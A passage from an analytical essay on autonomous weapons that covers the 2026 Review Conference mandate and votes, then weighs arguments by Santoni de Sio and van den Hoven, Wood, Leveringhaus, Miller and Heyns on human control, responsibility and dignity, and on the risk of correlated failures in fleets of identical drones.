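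The wording does rule out some uses that a very permissive government might want. A human has to exercise judgement however well the weapon performs, so nobody could lawfully hand software the whole decision, from choosing the area to judging whether the likely civilian harm was acceptable. In the earlier model, by contrast, the share of failures that people must prevent falls to zero once a weapon is reliable enough. But under this wording, an officer who approves a weapon's use after a few seconds' thought could claim to have exercised judgement. The word "meaningful" was originally included to rule out this kind of approval, and the December draft did not contain it.

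The requirement's scope also depends on how an autonomous weapon is defined. On the last day, the chair recorded that a system's capabilities determine whether it meets the definition, regardless of what its designers intended. He also explained that "specific group of targets" in the definition means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

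This is very close to the distinction Amoroso and Tamburrini drew between marking out a search area and firing at tanks the operator has seen. But a formation can move or disperse after the operator has identified it, and the missiles may then need the same limits as a weapon that searches for its own targets.

### The Review Conference and the votes

States met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November for the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the elements. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should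 be legally binding.

The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

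Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes a joint statement from September 2025 in which 42 states declared the draft elements ready for negotiation. Britain did not sign it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporters by August 2026, 66 of them parties to the Convention. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties (about 55%).

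But the Convention's parties decide by consensus, so a majority cannot overrule a minority. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays *The Guardian*, says that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty, but that Russia obstructed stricter limits by prolonging the talks and the United States did not support binding rules. When a government announces that 128 countries agreed on the September text, it means that none of them blocked it. Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus while opposing the purpose for which many other states wanted the text.

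The UN General Assembly can vote by majority. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC says that 163 states used it to call for the negotiation of an instrument. At least 35 of those states are outside the Convention, which has only 128 parties. The call has very broad political support, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige anyone to negotiate, and a state can vote for one while objecting to a mandate in Geneva.

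States that want binding rules could eventually negotiate without the objectors. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, and neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. Stop Killer Robots has urged states to begin with "all those who are willing to do so". Such a treaty could restore the requirements of predictability and reliability and add the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. However, it would not bind Russia or the United States, two of the states most able to build autonomous weapons. Both did consent to the weaker wording of September 2026.

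## Would a fully reliable weapon still need human involvement?

The central argument is that people need more control over a weapon when it is less reliable. This implies that they need less control as the weapon becomes more reliable, and eventually they may need none. People who think a machine should never decide whom to kill therefore need an argument that doesn't depend on weapons being unreliable.

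A weapon is reliable only at a particular task. A drone might never mistake anything else for an enemy tank, but someone still has to decide whether destroying the tanks is worth the danger to the village beside them, because that judgement is not part of the drone's task. The hard case is a weapon that also makes this judgement, and attacks only when a careful and lawful commander would. Nobody has built one, but imagining it helps show whether people want human control only as protection against failure.

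### Control and reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control requires more than a reliable machine. They build on "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the 1990s to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. Guidance control has two conditions, both about the process that leads a person to act.

The process must respond to reasons, which means that the person can recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it in a fairly broad range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help an injured stranger, but he lacks this kind of control if his phobia stops him. The process must also be the person's own. He must understand that his choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame him for them. A brainwashed person fails this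 condition because he may respond well to reasons that are really someone else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because he knowingly chose a random method and cannot use the coin as an excuse.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both conditions to it. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

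They take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if he would not have believed it if it were false. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error. It looked for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. This is still a problem of reliability, because tests with other backgrounds would have exposed it.

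A reliable weapon may not respond to people's reasons, because it can keep working perfectly after those reasons have changed. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) asks how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas once a war was over. The submarine might go on finding and sinking enemy warships without error when its owners no longer wanted them sunk, and working better would only make the result worse. A recall signal or a time limit would solve this problem without anyone having to watch the submarine.

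A reliable weapon can also fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has all the necessary understanding, even though the group does. A long run of successes could make this more likely, since commanders would have little reason to study the weapon's weaknesses.

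Neither condition requires a person to be present during an attack. The reasons the system follows may be those of its designers or of legislators, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control something from a distance and in advance. Their theory requires human reasons to govern even a perfectly reliable weapon, but that does not mean somebody has to supervise it.

### Wood's thermostat

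Wood rejects the tracking condition because people control many things that cannot respond to reasons. He sets the thermostat in his office to 72°F, and it switches the heating and air conditioning on and off to keep the room at that temperature. He clearly controls the thermostat. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood then has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason.

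Wood also imagines a more sophisticated thermostat, since someone might object that an ordinary one is merely automatic. It measures his body temperature, learns how his clothes and the sunlight affect him, and adjusts the room so that it always feels like 72°F to him. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and his colleague suffers. Wood has failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he is forgetful, but he insists that he still controls the thermostat, even if he can change its settings only early in the morning.

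The tracking condition is best read as applying to the thermostat and its owner together. When the owner learns about his colleague's illness, he can turn up the dial, so the combined system responds to that reason. His forgetfulness does not refute this, because guidance control requires only a capacity to respond to reasons, which people do not always use. Wood's stricter reading has some basis, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also complain that present-day robots cannot themselves follow the reasoning that the law of war requires.

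The thermostat that locks after breakfast is a harder case. If the owner knew about the meeting when he set it, Wood is right that he was merely careless. But if the colleague arrives unannounced at noon, the owner has a strong reason to warm the room but cannot. It seems natural to say that he has lost some control, even though the thermostat is still working as he set it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can also reply that the context determines which reasons a system must respond to. They would expect a robot in healthcare to respond more readily to a person's distress than one in a shop. A thermostat should allow for people's illnesses in a hospital ward but need not in an ordinary office. People can also arrange the surroundings so that the difficult reasons never come up, for example by giving self-driving cars lanes separate from cyclists. This is close to Wood's own argument for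 setting limits before launch.

The two sides also agree that control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. He meets both of their conditions for control, because the weapon serves his reasons and he understands what he is doing.

The weakness of this answer is that it depends heavily on which reasons count as relevant. Two people who disagree about that could agree about everything a weapon does and still disagree about whether it is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this. Their condition is still useful because it identifies something that reliability cannot give people, which is a way to change their minds. That matters far more for a submarine that patrols for months than for a missile that flies for thirty seconds.

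### Blame for harm that nobody foresaw

People normally blame someone for an accident only if he foresaw the harm or should have foreseen it. A driver who ignores his worn brakes is to blame if they cause a crash, but a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is not. Some philosophers infer that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap". They argue that nobody deserves blame for what a weapon did if nobody could have predicted it. They also argue that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it.

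Leveringhaus has several replies, of uneven strength. He points out that the gap concerns blame for past events, and that people can still be made responsible for supervising a weapon in future. This is little help if nobody can supervise the weapon. He also notes that, in one tradition of moral philosophy, a killing may be permissible because the target was liable to attack, however we judge the killer. That might justify killing an enemy soldier but not a bystander. States can also compensate people they harm, as the United States did after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians. Compensation matters to victims, but it does not show that anyone was at fault for a weapon's mistake.

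Leveringhaus's best reply is that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon knows it may do something unexpected, even though he cannot say what. The commander has chosen to impose that risk on others, who can blame him if the choice was reckless. Leveringhaus therefore thinks that autonomous weapons are troubling because they are unpredictable, and that nobody has shown them to be morally repugnant in themselves. He asks what would stop an autonomous submarine from mistaking a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, or a learning robot from treating all children as threats because one child threw a rock at it. He considers deploying these weapons reckless, with few exceptions, such as in extremely remote places.

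This reply becomes weaker as weapons improve. Crootof describes a careful operator who launches a thoroughly tested weapon. Nobody has been reckless, so there may be nobody to blame if it kills a bystander. The responsibility gap is therefore hardest to close when a weapon is nearly perfect, because using an unreliable weapon is reckless and a perfect one causes no accidents. People could blame a human supervisor, but this would be fair only if he had a real chance of preventing the death, which is unlikely when failures are very rare. Crootof's proposal to make states pay suits these cases better.

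The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) accepts more unpredictability than Leveringhaus does. For him, the question is whether the remaining control is morally acceptable in the circumstances. A weapon that learns might be acceptable if it cannot learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates where there are no civilians. His example is trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago. He also gives weight to what is at stake, such as a nation's survival, and mentions Ukraine's defence against Russia.

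The disagreement between them is smaller than it looks, because an abandoned trench line is similar to the remote places that Leveringhaus exempts. The appeal to the stakes is more worrying, because most governments at war believe that a great deal depends on winning, and this belief does not make a weapon safer for the people near it.

Miller treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm this from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his own action and, jointly with the others, for the death. This partly answers the worry that when everyone is responsible, nobody is. Armies can write these shared duties into people's jobs in advance, and Miller suggests that courts might hold a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, punishing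 commanders more heavily than their subordinates.

But joint responsibility works best when people know what they are doing together, since in Miller's account people act jointly when each correctly believes that their actions will together achieve a shared goal. If the drone crew set out to kill a bomber and the software mistakes a farmer for one, killing the farmer was nobody's shared goal. The account explains well why everyone who helped deploy a badly tested weapon shares the blame, but it gives no grounds for blaming anyone for an accident that careful people could not have foreseen.

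Miller would still prohibit all off-the-loop weapons. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one. One possible reason is that an enemy could jam or hijack the link the override depends on. He also allows some on-the-loop weapons whose overrides are almost useless. In one of his cases, a single attacker threatens to kill a very large number of civilians, and a weapon must respond so quickly that its operator cannot make an informed decision to stop it. Miller calls this a moral dilemma but thinks using the weapon could be justified, even with other civilians nearby. If so, it is hard to see why he would forbid an off-the-loop weapon in an empty desert, where it would endanger far fewer people.

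Miller's deeper reason for wanting humans in control is that machines cannot recognise moral considerations. They can only follow substitutes that programmers choose, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in light blue uniforms who are not close to anyone else. He thinks these substitutes will probably never match the judgement of competent soldiers. This prediction about reliability may be wrong, in which case the remaining objection is that the machine does not understand what it is doing when it kills.

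### Dignity and the decision to kill

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the lawyer Christof Heyns separates the question "can they do it?" from the question "should they do it?" He had previously investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, and in 2013 he called on states to stop developing autonomous weapons until they agreed how to deal with them.

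Whether machines *can* do it depends on whether they would follow the law of war at least as well as people do. Heyns imagines a test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine directed. He does not demand perfection, because soldiers often break the law themselves. He expects machines to pass in more and more situations, though he doubts they will ever reliably judge whether harm to civilians is excessive.

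Even if machines prove fully reliable, Heyns thinks they should not have the power of life and death over people without meaningful human control. His argument concerns only force against people, so it does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

He argues mainly that killing someone requires human deliberation about the actual circumstances, and that a death without it is arbitrary and so violates the right to life. He compares an autonomous weapon to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think that a legislature violates the right to life if it requires judges to impose a death sentence on everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge must consider each case. People who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon similarly decide in advance that whoever fits a description will die.

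Heyns also argues that these weapons treat people as objects to destroy and deprive them of any hope of mercy. A soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy can still decide not to. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, came across a badly damaged American bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. A machine that used force whenever the law allowed would have destroyed the bomber. Heyns adds that these weapons also threaten the dignity of the people on whose behalf they kill, because those people give up a moral choice that ought to be theirs.

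The obvious objection is that bombs and shells do not deliberate either. Leveringhaus compares an autonomous weapon to a mortar. When a soldier fires a shell towards enemy positions, it may kill any or none of the men there. The only explanation for why it killed one man and not another is that he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus sees no moral difference when a machine picks one soldier out of a group it was programmed to attack. He also doubts that NATO's pilots in the Kosovo war, who bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, were thinking much about the value of human life.

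This is a good objection to the idea that someone must deliberate about each victim. It is weaker against the idea that someone must deliberate about each *attack*, because the soldier with the mortar knows roughly what is happening and decides to fire now. Someone who sent out a weapon yesterday to find and kill enemy soldiers has made a much less specific decision. Heyns does not require a human decision every time a weapon releases force. He thinks a weapon might be acceptable if a person chose a particular commander as its target and sent it into the building where he was, to strike soon afterwards. His view therefore rules out long, open-ended searches for people more clearly than it rules out autonomy.

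Soldiers sometimes show mercy by sparing people they could lawfully kill, but they also kill people out of fear or revenge. Heyns accepts that a robot might approach a suspicious person and fire only if that person shot first, while a frightened soldier might shoot at once. An army could program its robots to spare more people than the law requires. The robots could not make an exception for someone whose situation nobody had foreseen, but this general policy might save more lives than individual acts of mercy do.

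Heyns would keep the ban on fully autonomous weapons even if they saved many lives, and this is the hardest problem for his position. Suppose machines would wrongly kill 60 civilians in a war where soldiers would wrongly kill 100. Under his ban, 40 more civilians would die. He replies that societies already reject some measures that might save lives, such as torture and mass surveillance, and that the right to life protects a dignified life, not just survival. But the comparison with torture is imperfect. The enemy soldiers whom the ban protects from machines may lawfully be killed by other means, while the 40 civilians, who also have dignity, may not lawfully be attacked at all.

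Leveringhaus defends a weaker view that avoids this problem. He thinks something valuable is lost when nobody can refuse to carry out a killing, even if the killing wrongs no one. He also thinks a large enough reduction in deaths would outweigh that loss, and he expects supporters of autonomous weapons to prove the reduction. This seems more reasonable than an absolute ban, but it makes reliability matter again, because saving enough lives could justify removing the person who might have refused to fire.

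### Should machines and soldiers meet the same standard?

Soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, misread situations and sometimes commit crimes, and armies send them into battle anyway. It may therefore seem unfair to reject a machine for being unpredictable if it behaves better than they do.

Leveringhaus gives three answers to this argument. First, autonomous weapons will not replace soldiers in every role, and the soldiers who remain will still make mistakes. Second, the weapons are unlikely to perform better than people with present technology. Third, a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than any one soldier. The second answer was a judgement about the technology of 2022, and only new tests can show whether it still holds for a particular weapon and task. The third is less likely to become outdated, but it does not apply to every machine, since a small drone with one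 grenade can do less harm than a soldier with a machine gun. The third answer supports stricter rules for more destructive weapons, whether a person or a machine aims them.

Heyns thinks autonomous weapons should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier, even if the legal rules stay the same. He points out that people expect more skill from a medical specialist than from a general practitioner, and more safety from airlines than from road traffic. He also observes that other soldiers usually judge a soldier accused of wrongdoing and tend to sympathise with him. If machines only had to match what armies tolerate in soldiers, they would get the same leniency even though nobody has any reason to sympathise with them.

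There is a strong case for setting the same limit on wrongful harm for soldiers and machines, because the harm to a civilian is the same whichever kills him. But armies have good reason to demand more evidence before trusting a new machine. They have long experience of how soldiers behave, and they can question a soldier, punish him or relieve him of duty, whereas they know much less about how a new machine will behave.

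Identical machines can also fail together, which an average failure rate does not show. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrongful attack on a given day, and that their mistakes are independent. The army should expect one wrongful attack a day, and the chance of ten or more in a day is about one in nine million. Now suppose that 1,000 drones run the same software, and that on one day in 1,000, conditions trigger a flaw that makes every drone carry out a wrongful attack. The average is still one a day, but all 1,000 attacks happen on the same day.

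The two forces would be equally bad if only the total number of deaths mattered. But a thousand wrongful attacks in one day could overwhelm hospitals or provoke a wider war, and they could all happen before anyone understood the problem. To reduce the chance of such a day to one in a million, the army would need software that fails a thousand times less often than each soldier. An enemy who discovered the flaw could also trigger it in every drone.

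Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a flaw in every drone with one update, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. Soldiers' mistakes are not fully independent either. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same system, and a criminal order can lead a whole unit to commit the same crime. Machines and soldiers therefore differ in degree, but the difference is likely to be large when thousands of machines run identical software.

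This justifies a stricter standard for a large fleet than for a single weapon. An army could meet it partly by launching drones in small groups, so that a flaw can be noticed before the rest take off, or by using different software in different groups. It should also give someone a working signal to stop the whole fleet at once, which might prevent more harm than having a thousand operators each watch one drone that almost never fails.

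Shared flaws also make it harder to know whether a weapon is reliable. Thousands of identical drones may all have a flaw that appears only in freezing fog, and testing more of them in clear weather would not reveal it. An army with a perfectly reliable weapon might still have good reason to keep the stop signal, because it could not be sure the weapon was perfect.
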